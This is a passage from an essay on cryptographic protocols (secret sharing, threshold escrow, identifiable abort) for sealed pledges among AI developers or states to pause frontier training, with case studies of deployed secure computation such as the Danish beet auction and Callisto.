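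Collusion between trustees is also hard to detect, because two of them could combine their shares in private. *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow* (Mangipudi, Lu and Kate, 2021) proposes using deposits to deter it. Each escrow agent deposits cryptocurrency, which it gets back when the condition for unsealing is met. But anyone who holds a particular secret key can take the deposits, and if agents collude to unseal the message early, at least one of them can obtain that key and take all the others' money. Mangipudi and colleagues show that, in equilibrium, rational agents don't collude, and they have built a prototype. For pledges, the scheme would also need an expiry date, since the condition might never be met.

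Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues address a subtler kind of collusion, in which the shareholders run their own secure computation to extract only part of the secret. Their form of secret sharing lets someone prove that an illegal reconstruction took place, so the colluders can face a penalty. Gong, Kate and colleagues offer two more mechanisms to deter collusion in groups where some members are rational and others are malicious.

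Deposits work best against people who want money. A government that badly wants to know whether its rival would pause could compensate the trustees for whatever they lost. The colluders could also bind each other with a larger deposit that any whistle-blower would forfeit. Deposits also don't deter a hacker who breaks into two trustees' computers, since the hacker doesn't need anyone's agreement.

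### When somebody quits

A protocol is fair if either everyone learns the result or nobody does. An aborter, a party that quits while the protocol is running, can make it unfair by leaving after it learns the result but before the others do.

This isn't a serious problem if most of the trustees are honest, because an honest majority can guarantee an output, as Shi and colleagues note. For example, if one of five trustees quits, the other four can identify it, rebuild its shares and continue, though they can then tolerate only one colluder instead of two.

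Without an honest majority, no protocol can guarantee fairness in general. Richard Cleve proved this in 1986 by studying two parties who toss a coin by exchanging messages. At each stage, each party has a provisional result that it would use if the other quit. These results are unrelated at the start, before the parties have communicated, but must agree by the end. So at some point one party knows noticeably more about the final result than the other, and it can quit if it doesn't like what it sees. More rounds make this advantage smaller but never remove it.

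The theorem matters most for a pledge between two states. If either might cheat, the honest party is only half of the group, which isn't a majority. On their own, the two states can generally achieve at most what Shi and colleagues call "security with abort", in which the inputs stay secret but a cheat can stop the computation before the other side gets an output.

Gordon, Hazay, Katz and Lindell showed in 2008, however, that two parties can compute some simple functions fairly, including whether both answered yes. For two states that would each pause only if the other did, the protocol would need to compute only this. But the states would still have to exchange signed pledges, and whichever received the other's pledge first could keep it and send nothing back.

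Shi and colleagues dismiss the danger of an abort in their auctions because nobody gains if the computation stops. But a developer that aborts the computation for a pause keeps training, which may be what it wanted, and it may have learned that its rivals were ready to stop.

Outside trustees are the most direct remedy, because they restore the honest majority. Two governments could each name two trustees and agree on a fifth. Any three could finish the count, so neither side's trustees could block it alone. However, the fifth trustee could help either side's pair read every answer.

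Another remedy is gradual release. Suppose two states have each encrypted a signed pledge with a 128-bit key. They take turns revealing their keys, one bit at a time. A state that quits is never more than one bit ahead, so the other has at most twice as many possible keys left to try. This works well if they have similar computing power. But if one has 1,000 times as much as the other, it can quit when its own search will take a day, and the other will need more than five years. In the example, the largest of the five developers has only 3.5 times as much computing power as the smallest, so the smallest would need about a week.

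The parties could also use encryption that opens by itself after a delay. Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler describe two traditional methods. One is a time-lock puzzle, which a computer can solve only by running continuously for at least a certain time. The other relies on trusted agents who promise to withhold the information until a set date. If the developers sealed their answers in time-lock puzzles, D could no longer spoil the count by refusing to open its envelope. But anyone could solve the puzzles after a failed count, so every answer would eventually become public.

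Deposits can discourage quitting too. In the scheme Ma and colleagues use, a party locks up money along with its commitment and gets the money back by opening the commitment before a deadline. If it misses the deadline, the recipient takes the money. The deposit has to be larger than what the party would gain by quitting. If D no longer wants a six-month pause that would cost it $10 billion, a $1 billion deposit won't stop it from quitting.

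### The closest existing designs

Arun and colleagues' escrow comes close to what the developers need. People file sealed allegations, each with its own threshold, and the system releases a group of matching allegations once the group is large enough to meet every member's threshold. If three people have filed with thresholds of 2, 3 and 5, the system releases nothing. If a fourth person then files with a threshold of 3, it releases the allegations with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3. The same rule produced a pause by A, B, C and D. Arun and colleagues prove that the system releases a group exactly when all its members' thresholds are met, and that until then any minority of corrupt servers learns neither the accusers' names nor the content of the allegations.

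They also deal with probing, in which an attacker files a fake allegation to find out whether any real ones exist. The servers compare only allegations that are waiting for the same number of matches, so a fake is as likely to be revealed as the allegation it detects, and it would be revealed under the attacker's real name. Signed pledges deter probing in a similar way, because a developer that answers yes out of curiosity may be bound by that answer.

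The developers couldn't adopt this system as it is, because its servers can see each filing's threshold. This does little harm when the identities of the filer and the accused are hidden from the servers. But all the developers' filings would be about the same pause, so the operator of a single server could read the minimums 2, 3, 3 and 4 and do the whole count alone. Arun and colleagues accepted some leakage to keep the work per filing constant, however many allegations were already in the system. With only five pledges, the parties can use a slower method that hides everything but the result.

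Speed shouldn't be an obstacle for five companies deciding whether to stop for six months. Arun and colleagues tested their prototype with up to nine servers, spread from Virginia to Mumbai, and a million allegations already on file. Registering took tens of seconds, mostly because of network delays, and the servers could process at most a few allegations a minute.

Harvard and Psst's prototype also holds reports until enough matching ones arrive. The whistleblower's device encrypts each report so that only the intended recipient can read it, then splits the encrypted report among independent servers. Even if all the server operators colluded, they would obtain only an encrypted report. But they can see which organisation and type of wrongdoing each report concerns. The recipient sets one threshold for everybody.

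IPTF's petition is a better model for large groups, such as researchers planning a walkout. Each signature proves that the signer is eligible, and no operator has to check it. Observers can't link a person's signatures on different petitions. Anyone can verify from the blockchain whether the petition reached its threshold, even after the site that hosted it shuts down. A petition can also set a separate threshold for each group. A walkout could require a minimum number of signers at every lab, and a pause could require at least three American developers and two Chinese ones.

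### How long a seal lasts

A failed pledge may stay sensitive for decades, especially if a government made it. The seal therefore has to resist attacks that use future computers and mathematics, as well as today's attacks.

Most cryptography relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and AI is now helping to attack them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for signatures that resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours with about $100,000 of usage. In September, PostQuantum.com reported that RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, had been factored with Claude's help, 16 days after the slightly smaller RSA-260 was factored. Ordinary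 RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits and are far harder to factor, but these results make it risky to assume that a seal will hold for 30 years.

The two attacks threaten different parts of the protocol. HAWK is a signature scheme, so breaking it would let someone forge a pledge but not read one. The parties mainly need signatures to stay secure while the pledges are in force. RSA can also encrypt messages, and anyone who recorded those messages could read them years later if the encryption were broken.

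Shamir's secret sharing doesn't rely on a hard problem. Trustee 1's share from A fits a yes and a no equally well, so a faster computer wouldn't help the trustee work out which one A chose. In a thesis on timed release, Watanabe suggests using this kind of security for messages meant for the distant future.

The protocol is weakest when the developers deliver their shares to the trustees. If they send the shares over the internet under ordinary encryption, an eavesdropper can record them, wait until the encryption can be broken, and combine any two trustees' shares. Five developers and three trustees require only 15 deliveries, so the developers could carry the shares by hand. They could also divide the signed pledges into shares instead of encrypting them.

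The parties can also choose between commitment schemes. A hash hides the answer only as long as nobody can break the hash function. A Pedersen commitment, which Arun and colleagues use to check shares, hides the answer from any computer, however powerful. It relies on a hard computational problem only to stop the sender from changing the answer, and that protection is needed only until the count is over.

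Arun and colleagues' method for matching allegations and checking identities is less secure over the long term than other parts of their system. It relies on a problem that a large quantum computer could solve, so someone with old records might eventually link allegations to names. *Threshold Reporting Protocol for Traceability in Anonymous Social Networks* (Blazy and Mallordy, 2025) includes a version of its protocol based on lattice problems, a class of mathematical problems that many cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. HAWK also relied on a lattice problem, but a different and less studied one.

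Even perfect secret sharing fails if an attacker steals enough shares. Trustees should delete their shares after a failed count, but nobody can be sure that they have. If the pledges stay open for a year, the trustees can refresh the shares every month by adding shares of a new random line that crosses the axis at 0, like E's. The answers stay the same, but a hacker can't recover them by combining a share from March with one from June.

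## What the result gives away, and whether a defector can stay unnamed

Even if nobody breaks a seal, each party learns the result of the count and can combine it with its own answer to draw conclusions about the others. No protocol can prevent this, as *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) explains. Researchers call it "acceptable leakage", but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable in a given case. Having a trusted third party or a secure hardware module announce the result doesn't help, because the same analysis applies, according to *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019).

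A refuser never pledges, an aborter quits while the protocol is running, and a defector breaks a pledge after it has become binding. The case for hiding the party's name is very different for each.

### What a failed count reveals about refusers

Suppose that K of n parties must sign and too few do. At most K − 1 signed, so at least n − K + 1 refused. A party that signed can conclude that at least n − K + 1 of the other n − 1 parties refused.

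The last column of the table assumes that each rival was equally likely to sign or refuse, independently of the others.

| Parties | Threshold | What a signer learns from a failure | Chance that a particular rival refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | The other party refused | 100% |
| 5 | 5 | At least 1 of the other 4 refused | 53% |
| 5 | 4 | At least 2 of the other 4 refused | 64% |
| 5 | 3 | At least 3 of the other 4 refused | 80% |
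| 5 | 2 | All of the other 4 refused | 100% |

If a commitment between two parties fails, a party that signed knows the other refused. With five parties and a threshold of four, a signer can only become somewhat more suspicious of each rival. Lower thresholds are easier to reach, but they expose refusers more when too few parties sign.

A failure can reveal who refused, but not who signed. If one of two states signs and the other refuses, the refuser learns nothing, because its own refusal guaranteed the failure. With any number of parties, a failed count is always consistent with everybody else having refused, so it can never prove that a particular party signed. The seal was meant mainly to protect parties that were willing to pause, and it keeps their signatures secret after a failure even when there are only two parties.

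Outside knowledge can narrow down who refused. If everyone knows that E will never sign, A can infer from a failed count with a threshold of four that at least one of B, C and D refused too. If the heads of B and C have publicly called for a pause, suspicion will fall on D, perhaps wrongly.

Open pledges also leave fewer parties who could be the refuser. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (Cashman, 2026) gives an example in which one employee has signed a public letter and two more are willing to follow in turn. The remaining two will each sign only if five names appear, so an administrator can collect just those two signatures in private and publish them together. But if only one of the two signs, that person knows who didn't.

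A successful count reveals who refused. When the trustees release the pledges of A, B, C and D, everyone can see that E's is missing.

Studies of the gender pay gap in Boston, which used secure computation to combine salary data, faced the same problem. If two people compute their average salary, each can work out the other's, so the designers recommended at least five contributors. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) later measured the loss of privacy as a fall in entropy, the uncertainty that remains about a person's salary. Keeping the fall below 5% requires at least five other participants who aren't working with the attacker, and keeping it to 1% requires 24. A pledge count has the advantage of announcing only success or failure, but there are fewer than 24 frontier developers for a defector to hide among.

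### Pooled answers and repeated counts

Signers can learn more by telling each other that they signed. If c of them do, they know that at least n − K + 1 of the remaining n − c parties refused, so any K − 1 signers can together name every refuser. With five developers and a threshold of four, A and B together learn that at least two of C, D and E refused. If D also signed and tells them, all three know that C and E refused.

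In a design that uses commitment schemes, a developer can, without breaking the protocol, open its own sealed answer after the count and prove that it was ready to pause. A company that critics accuse of racing might be eager to prove this. Once three of the five have opened their answers, the other two are no longer anonymous.

Designers of voting systems try to prevent this by ensuring that voters can't prove how they voted. A pledge protocol could try the same, but signers need evidence in case an administrator drops their pledges. Cashman proposes a signed receipt for each accepted submission, so that a participant can challenge an omission privately. If only willing parties submit anything, the receipt is also evidence that its holder signed.

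Repeated counts reveal more. Suppose the developers fail to reach a threshold of four, then try three and fail again. If A signed both times, it knows that at least three rivals refused to pause at a threshold of three, though some of them may have been willing to pause at four.

A count with separate minimums tests every size in one run, so a single failure can reveal as much as a series of them. Suppose A, which would pause with just one partner, learns that no group formed. It can conclude that:

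- at least one rival refused outright
- at least two wouldn't have joined a pause of four
- at least three wouldn't have joined a pause of three
- nobody would have paused with A alone.

Changing the members reveals more than changing the threshold. If a test for unanimity among all five members fails and a second test without E succeeds, everyone knows that E was the holdout, provided the others' answers stayed the same. Baccarini and colleagues found that if one person drops out between two salary computations and everyone else stays, subtraction gives that person's exact salary. If the person takes part in both, the risk depends on how many of the others are new. Baccarini and colleagues recommend replacing half of the others, and in a group with ten others, the second computation then discloses about 31% as much as the first. This remedy can't be used for a pause, because half the frontier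 developers can't be replaced.

The simplest defence is to limit the number of counts. The parties could fix the membership and possible thresholds beforehand, and agree not to hold another count for six months. This would also slow down a developer that signs only to probe its rivals, though the risk of being bound already discourages this kind of probing.

Adding noise to the result works less well. The protocol can't announce false successes, because they would bind developers whose conditions didn't hold, so it would have to announce false failures. Suppose that two states each have a 50% chance of signing, and that the protocol reports a failure 10% of the time even when both have signed. After a failure, a state that signed can still be 91% sure that the other refused, and one in ten agreed pauses is lost. With a false-failure rate of 50%, the signer would be only 67% sure, but half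 of the agreed pauses would be lost. Repeating the count to recover the lost pauses would gradually remove the protection.

### Failure privacy and attempt privacy

Failure privacy hides signers' names when a count fails, and attempt privacy also hides the count itself from outsiders. Outsiders who know about a campaign can tell that it failed when no list appears.

Keeping pledges private after an agreement fails is realistic even for a few closely watched firms or states, because the result alone can't prove that anybody signed. The greater danger is that an insider leaks a pledge or a willing party reveals its own.

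Keeping the attempt itself private is much less realistic. When professors sign a letter, the university that might punish them isn't a signatory and may never hear of the attempt. Among developers, the rivals that might exploit an offer take part in the count, so they know about the attempt. At best, the developers could hide it from investors, journalists and the public, and only if everyone who had to approve a pledge stayed quiet.

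It might be better to make the attempts routine. Every developer could submit a sealed yes or no on the first day of each quarter, whether or not anyone was hoping for a pause. Cashman similarly suggests using decoy traffic to hide genuine submissions. Outsiders would then learn little from a count taking place. But the participants would learn a little more from each failure, so the counts should be infrequent.

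### Naming a party that quits

A refuser can legitimately stay out by submitting a sealed no, so an aborter has no excuse for disrupting the count. An aborter that could stay anonymous could ruin one count after another.

A cryptographic protocol can't always stop a party from taking the result and quitting, but it can often let the others agree on which party did it (Ciampi, Ravi and colleagues, *Round-Optimal Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort*). *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, 2015) began the systematic study of protocols that identify at least one cheater whenever they abort. *Cheater Identification on a Budget* (Baum, Melissaris and colleagues) gives an efficient version for cases where most parties may be corrupt.

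Much of their protocol runs in a preparatory stage, before any party's answer is used. Each party commits to the random numbers it will use and signs every message it sends. If the preparation breaks down, the parties open their random numbers, replay the stage and see whose messages don't match. This reveals no answers. Later, when a party has a secret input, it keeps its random numbers secret, and the parties that receive its messages open theirs to show they followed the rules.

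Some methods of identification are unsuitable for pledges. The method in Northeastern University's *Secure Multiparty Computation With Identifiable Abort From Vindicating Release* selectively reveals committed inputs, which here are the answers that the parties want to hide.

Baum and colleagues suggest that the honest parties can exclude the cheat and start again. Five developers with a threshold of four could do this once, but all four remaining developers would then have to sign. Two states couldn't do it at all. The restarted count would also have nearly the same members, so if the aborter had already seen a result, it could compare the two results. Since computers and networks fail, the rules should allow a short time to reconnect before anyone treats a silent party as an aborter.

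### Why enforcement needs a name

After a successful count, the signers know who has pledged, so a defector can hide only among them. It may still want to hide, because a fine, a lost deposit or a ban on buying chips can be limited to the defector only if someone knows which signer it is.

Reputational damage also depends on others knowing which state violated the agreement. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that this damage would be the great powers' main reason to comply with an agreement whose members can't switch off each other's AI infrastructure.

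The alternative is a collective trigger, under which any detected breach releases every party from its commitment. Economists have studied this arrangement in cartels, which also have to deter secret cheating without a court to enforce their promises. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) presents the standard model.

In one model of a cartel, several firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not its rivals' output, so it cannot tell whether a low price means that somebody has secretly produced too much or that demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed period before returning to the cartel, and nobody has to identify a cheat.

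If the punishment is long enough, no firm cheats. But weak demand still sometimes sets off a price war. The firms can all work out that nobody cheated, but they have to carry out the punishment anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't.

### The cost of false alarms

An earlier example can show how this would work for a pause. In that example, racing was worth 0 to each of five developers, a joint pause was worth 3, and racing while the others paused was worth 4. Suppose these are monthly payoffs and an alarm ends the pause permanently. Each month, monitoring has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if everyone complies, and a 20% chance of raising an alarm if somebody is cheating.

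An honest pause lasts 20 months on average and is worth 60 to each developer. A developer that cheats from the start gets 4 a month for an average of five months, or 20. Cheating therefore leaves it worse off, even though the monitors miss the cheating in four months out of five. In this example, the trigger deters cheating as long as the chance of an alarm is more than a third higher when somebody cheats.

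But a false alarm can end a pause that everyone is honoring. If the false alarm rate is 5% a month, an honest pause has only a 54% chance of lasting a year, compared with 89% if the rate is 1%. The parties could make the alarm less sensitive, but they would then miss more real breaches.

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, show how too much secrecy can make any such arrangement fail. In the repeated games they study, the players' signals about past behaviour satisfy differential privacy, meaning that one player's action can change the probability of any signal only slightly. If the signals are private enough, the players do roughly what they would do if they played only once, so in a prisoner's dilemma they all defect.

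For example, suppose one developer's cheating could multiply the chance of an alarm by at most 1.105. The monthly risk would rise from 5% to about 5.5%, and cheating would be worth about 72, compared with 60 for complying. The theorem doesn't rule out a collective trigger, because an alarm can respond strongly to cheating without depending on who cheated. The result matters most for large groups, where each player barely affects the total, but if one of five frontier developers resumed training, the total would change substantially.

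### Why a pause is harder to protect than a cartel

A pause is harder to restore than a cartel's high prices. A price war doesn't permanently change the market, but if everyone races for six months after an alarm, they will still have the models they built. To limit this damage, an alarm could raise a compute cap by one step instead of removing it. Finke proposes similar gradual increases for relaxing an agreement once it is safe to do so.

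A defector may also gain a lead that it keeps after the pause ends. In the example, a cheat has a 26% chance of avoiding an alarm for six months, in which case the firms that kept their promises would have lost six months. If that time gave the cheat a decisive advantage, cheating would be the better choice once the advantage was worth more than about 173, which is not quite three times the value of complying. The risk of an alarm wouldn't do much to deter a company that expected to win control of the most important technology in history.

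Release also does not punish a developer that would rather race. A signer that had changed its mind could deliberately cause an alarm and get out of the pause without anyone knowing it was responsible. Existing treaties make leaving more public. Finke surveyed a group of treaties that includes the main nuclear arms treaties and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole agreement. Most let individual states withdraw instead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also required a departing state to disclose the extraordinary events behind its decision. A pause with a similar exit would let members leave without cheating, but the others would know who had left.

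An unnamed defector may not stay unnamed for long. If two states have agreed to pause and an alarm is genuine, the honest one knows immediately that the other cheated. With five developers, an honest signer has four suspects, but the innocent ones have good reason to open their records to inspectors, so the one that refuses becomes the obvious culprit.

### Unsealing a name in stages

The parties could instead keep a suspect's name sealed until somebody has examined the evidence. Cashman notes that cryptographers have designed credentials that hide a person's identity unless specified conditions are met. For a pause, monitoring reports could carry code numbers instead of names. Each member of a five-person panel would hold part of the key that links the codes to the developers, and any three members together could use it.

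1. An alarm goes off. The panel sees the evidence and the code number, and the other signers learn only that there has been an alarm.
2. If at least three panel members find the evidence sufficient, they unseal the name for themselves.
3. They give the developer a short time to explain the evidence or stop the violation.
4. If it does neither, they reveal its name to the other signers, who can impose penalties or withdraw.

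This still allows individual punishment and reduces the harm from false alarms. If the panel dismissed nine out of ten false alarms, the monthly chance of wrongly ending the pause would fall from 5% to 0.5%. An honest pause would then have a 94% chance of lasting a year.

Cryptography can require three panel members to agree before a name is unsealed, but it can't make them judge the evidence fairly, and three who colluded could unseal a name with no evidence. The panel would also have to work fast, because four months of deliberation could give a defector time to build a frontier data centre. The fastest construction so far took about that long, which is partly why Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. Code numbers also can't hide much if the evidence is a satellite image of a known company's data centre.

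A pact between two parties can't work without revealing who defected, because the honest party can infer from a reliable alarm that the other one did. Among four or five developers, a pact that keeps the defector unnamed could work in principle if false alarms are rare, cheating can't quickly produce a decisive lead, and every signer prefers a joint pause to a race. Those conditions are too demanding to rely on. A suspect's name can reasonably stay sealed while a panel checks the evidence, but once the panel has confirmed a serious breach, the other signers need to know who committed it.

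## Secure computation in actual use

Secure multi-party computation has been used in practice since 2008, often for calculations much bigger than counting five pledges. Farmers, employers and government agencies have used it to compute a joint result without showing each other their data. How far their experience applies to a pause depends on what they could have gained by cheating and what they had to do once they had the result.

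### An auction for beet farmers

Danish farmers grew sugar beets for a single company, Danisco, under contracts that fixed how much each could deliver. When the European Union cut its support for beet production, the farmers needed a market to trade these contracts. But a farmer's bids would have revealed how productive and financially secure the farm was, and Danisco could have used this information when it renegotiated prices.

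The solution was to split the auctioneer's job among three servers, as Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues describe in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*. Danisco ran one, the growers' association another, and the research team the third. No server could read a bid alone, though any two could have done so together.

The auction took place on 14 January 2008, with 1,229 bidders. Bidders could state how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 prices. The servers compared total supply with total demand at the middle price, discarded half the range, and repeated this about 12 times to find the price where the two matched. They disclosed that price, the amount each farmer would trade at it, and a few bids needed to settle the margin. Bidders traded about 25,000 tons of production rights.

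The researchers didn't time the real auction, because they had told the farmers that the servers would compute only the result. *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* (Talviste, 2015) puts the time at about 30 minutes, mostly for decryption. A pledge count with separate minimums requires a similar but far smaller search. The auction handled about 9 million numbers, while five developers considering five sizes of pause would enter 25 numbers.

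The protocol assumed that all three server operators would follow the rules, and none of them seriously suspected the others of sabotage. They mainly wanted to avoid being responsible for the farmers' secrets and having to negotiate at length over who could see what. The system also had no protection against cheating bidders. Bogetoft and colleagues thought this risk was small because the bidders wanted the auction to work. A farmer who entered a false bid might also have ended up with an unwanted trade.

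### Wages in Boston

Employers in Boston used a simpler protocol to measure pay gaps. *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes two live rounds, with about 40 employers in 2015 and about 70 in 2016. Each employer entered its total pay by gender and job category. Its web browser added a random number to each total to disguise it, then sent the result to a server at Boston University. The browser also encrypted the random number so that only the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which ran the study, could read it.

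If an employer's total was 500 and its random number was 8,300, the university saw 8,800 and the council saw 8,300. The university added up the disguised totals, and the council subtracted the random numbers. The result was the combined pay across all employers, which was all the council learned. Lapets and colleagues report no running time, but the calculation is only addition.

The university and the council could have read every employer's figures if they had colluded. The designers relied on incentives to prevent this, since both organisations wanted the study to succeed and a leak would have exposed them to liability. Some employers still insisted on non-disclosure agreements, although the data they sent was meaningless by itself. Lapets and colleagues thought a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties would have protected the employers better.

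There is some evidence that secrecy makes organisations more willing to take part. In Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023), a representative of the study credits the secure platform for employers' willingness to share their data, though the representative has an interest in promoting the study.

Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* reports that the state chose the university's system for statewide wage reports in 2025, but had not yet started using it then. A new law requires employers with at least 100 workers to submit wage data, so the state, unlike the organisers of a voluntary pause, doesn't have to persuade participants to join.

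### Tax records in Estonia

A much more demanding calculation took place in Estonia in 2015. Universities wanted to know whether computing students were failing to graduate on time because they had jobs. Answering this required linking tax and education records, which tax secrecy rules normally prevented.

*Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how two government agencies split more than 10 million tax records and 600,000 education records into shares. Three hosts held the shares: the finance ministry's IT centre, the state's information system authority, and Cybernetica, the company that supplied the software. The researchers received only statistics, which showed, among other things, that computing undergraduates didn't work more than other undergraduates.

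The servers took 16 days to prepare the data, but the institutional work took much longer. The data protection regulator replied in January 2014 that the study needed no permit because it wouldn't process personal data. The analysis ended 17 months later. During that time, the finance ministry's IT centre reviewed the source code. It had nobody qualified to assess the cryptography, so it relied on academic peer review. The three hosts also signed a contract promising not to collude.

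Any host could stop the calculation by switching off its server, and the others couldn't restart it without that host. Bogdanov and colleagues count this as a benefit because it gave the finance ministry control over the tax data. In a pledge count, the same power would let a host that opposed a pause prevent one.

Mistakes were hard to notice because nobody could look at the data. One script mishandled missing values, so most students appeared to have no income. Correcting this took six days of computing, and an analyst then ran the old script by mistake, which added another eight. Somebody also mislabelled the students' study status. The resulting graphs looked plausible, so the researchers discovered the error too late to redo them all. In a pledge count, a similar mistake could turn a yes into a no, and the result would look to the parties like an ordinary failure. They should therefore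 rehearse the count with made-up answers.

Estonian researchers have since used the same software to study the employment of students with special educational needs, as Cybernetica's *National special education data analysed securely* describes.

### When companies didn't want the secrecy

In 2011, members of Estonia's IT industry association, some of them presumably competitors, twice used secure computation to compare confidential figures such as profits and labour costs. Three of the companies hosted the servers, but one person administered all three because resources were short. According to Talviste, that person might have been able to reconstruct the original figures. A pause agreement would have the same weakness if its trustees shared a contractor to administer their servers.

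After the second round, the association's board decided that it didn't need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method. An earlier project, which tried in 2004 to introduce secure computation into an annual survey of American computer science departments, never got that far. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the technology was ready but met resistance. AI developers might likewise resist the technology or decide that they don't need the extra privacy, especially since several of their chief executives have already publicly endorsed a slowdown.

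### Phones, advertisements and satellites

Technology companies use secure computation on a larger scale. In Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, each phone or browser splits a value among a few servers, which learn only the total across many devices. Each device also proves that its value is within an allowed range, much as developers would prove that their answers were 0 or 1. The values stay private if at least one server is honest, but one dishonest server can corrupt the total.

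Mozilla tested Prio in its Firefox browser, and Apple and Google later used it to collect live statistics from their Covid-19 exposure notifications. A device can pass Prio's range check and still report something false. One false report hardly matters among millions of devices, but it could decide the result among five developers.

Google has also deployed a two-party protocol to measure whether advertisements lead to sales. Google knows who saw an advertisement, and the advertiser knows who bought the product. They learn how many people are on both lists and how much those people spent in total, but not who those people are. The protocol assumes that both companies follow the rules, which is reasonable between business partners because false sales figures would mostly mislead the advertiser that entered them.

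Satellite operators are a closer parallel to rival states. Governments may not want to reveal exactly where their satellites are, but satellites can collide if nobody compares their orbits. Researchers have demonstrated that two operators could calculate the risk of a collision without revealing the orbits to each other, but rival militaries have not been relying on this method. Even hostile operators would have a good reason to enter their true orbits, because a false one could lead to a collision that destroys their own satellite.

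Official statisticians have run pilots too. In 2022, the United Nations launched a laboratory in which the statistical offices of the United States, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands tested privacy technologies on trade data. These countries are allies, and an error in a trade statistic wouldn't seriously disadvantage any of them.

### Callisto

Callisto, an American nonprofit that works with survivors of sexual assault, runs the closest live system to a sealed pledge. Many survivors are reluctant to come forward unless they know the same person has assaulted somebody else. Callisto keeps each report encrypted until a second user names the same perpetrator. A lawyer then contacts each survivor separately to explain the options, and neither has to do anything further.

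Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Callisto*, describe the protocol. In outline:

1. The user identifies the perpetrator by a phone number, an email address or a social media page.
2. The user's computer and Callisto's key servers together turn this identifier into a long, random-looking number. The servers don't learn the identifier, and the same identifier always gives the same number.
3. From that number, the user's computer derives a matching tag and a straight line. The height at which the line crosses the vertical axis is a key, which locks the report.
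4. The computer stores the tag, the locked report and one point on the line. It encrypts the point so that only the lawyer can read it.
5. If two reports have the same tag, the database flags a match. The lawyer now has two points on the line, and can draw it, find the key and unlock both reports.

This is Shamir's secret sharing, but the line depends on the perpetrator's identity, so two users who have never met can produce points on the same line if they name the same perpetrator. A user can't unlock a report by filing it twice from the same account, because both filings produce the same point.

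Anybody who had the secret used in the second step could test a list of likely names against the tags, so Callisto divides it between two servers with different administrators. The nonprofit's staff can't read the reports, so a court can't order them to do so. After a match, lawyer-client privilege is meant to protect what the lawyer reads. The trustees of an AI pledge would need equally good protection against court orders.

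Callisto's threshold is always two, whereas the escrow that Arun and colleagues designed lets each person choose a threshold. Rajan and colleagues thought it unreasonable to ask somebody in distress to make that choice. They also objected to dividing trust among a group of outside organisations, because people find it hard to trust a group in which nobody is clearly accountable. Company boards might also find it hard to trust a panel of trustees, even if it is safer than a single referee.

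False entries have been a problem. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) report that assailants often enter their own social media details, presumably to find out whether anybody has named them, so the lawyer's first task is to verify each report. *Cryptography for #MeToo* (2019) proposes a design that would make false accusations traceable and also keep the identity of the accused confidential. Developers have a similar reason to probe each other. But a lawyer can't establish whether a company will keep a promise in the same way as they can question somebody about a past event.

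Universities originally hosted Callisto. According to its own figures, early users were six times as likely as others to report an assault, though people who sought out the service may already have been more inclined to report. Universities were slow to adopt it, and in October 2023 it opened to anyone with an American university email address. Callisto's *Our Impact* lists users in 49 states and some matches among three or more survivors. It gives no total number of accounts or matches, so it is hard to judge how often the system matches survivors.

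Callisto's matching service nearly closed in late 2024 for lack of money. Callisto appealed to donors and later announced that its board had voted unanimously to continue and that the matching system was available again. The stored reports had remained encrypted throughout. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Callisto Vault* listed the service as active in March 2026. An escrow that holds pledges for a year would also need funding in advance, since pledges can't take effect if the trustees close down first.

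### What carries over to a pause

Frontier AI developers have not reported using secure computation to reach an agreement with each other, so the argument that they could depends on how closely a pledge count resembles these other uses.

| System | Status | Parties supplying data | Incentive to lie | Consequence of a false input | Need for later enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish auction | Live | 1,229 farmers | Weak | An unwanted trade or a slightly wrong price | Low: Danisco already administered the contracts |
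| Boston wage study | Live | About 40, then about 70 employers | Weak, since no employer's figures are published | A misleading average | None |
| Estonian tax study | Live | 2 agencies | Very weak | Wrong statistics | Only to prevent collusion and delete the data |
| Advertising measurement | Live | 2 business partners | Usually weak | A misleading sales estimate | None for the result itself |
| Callisto | Live | Any number of users; 2 make a match | Strong for an assailant | A false match that could endanger a survivor | None: survivors choose what to do |
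| Satellite collisions | Demonstration | 2 operators | Weak, since both could lose a satellite | A missed collision warning | Little, since both want to avoid a collision |
| Pledge count | Proposed | About 5 developers, or 2 states | Strong | Some stop while a rival continues | Every day of the pause |

Three laptops ran an auction with 9 million numbers in 2008, so a few servers can easily count five pledges today. The auction is also evidence that organisations with conflicting interests can agree to run such a system together. Danisco and the beet growers did so when neither would have accepted the other as auctioneer.

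The Danish, Boston and Estonian systems, however, all assumed that the server operators would follow the protocol, so they didn't have to protect the calculation from sabotage by those operators. Stronger protocols exist, and Bogdanov and colleagues mention a prototype for comparing banks' financial data that could withstand active cheating. But a prototype that handled only 2,500 records is weak evidence of how a system would fare against a determined intelligence service.

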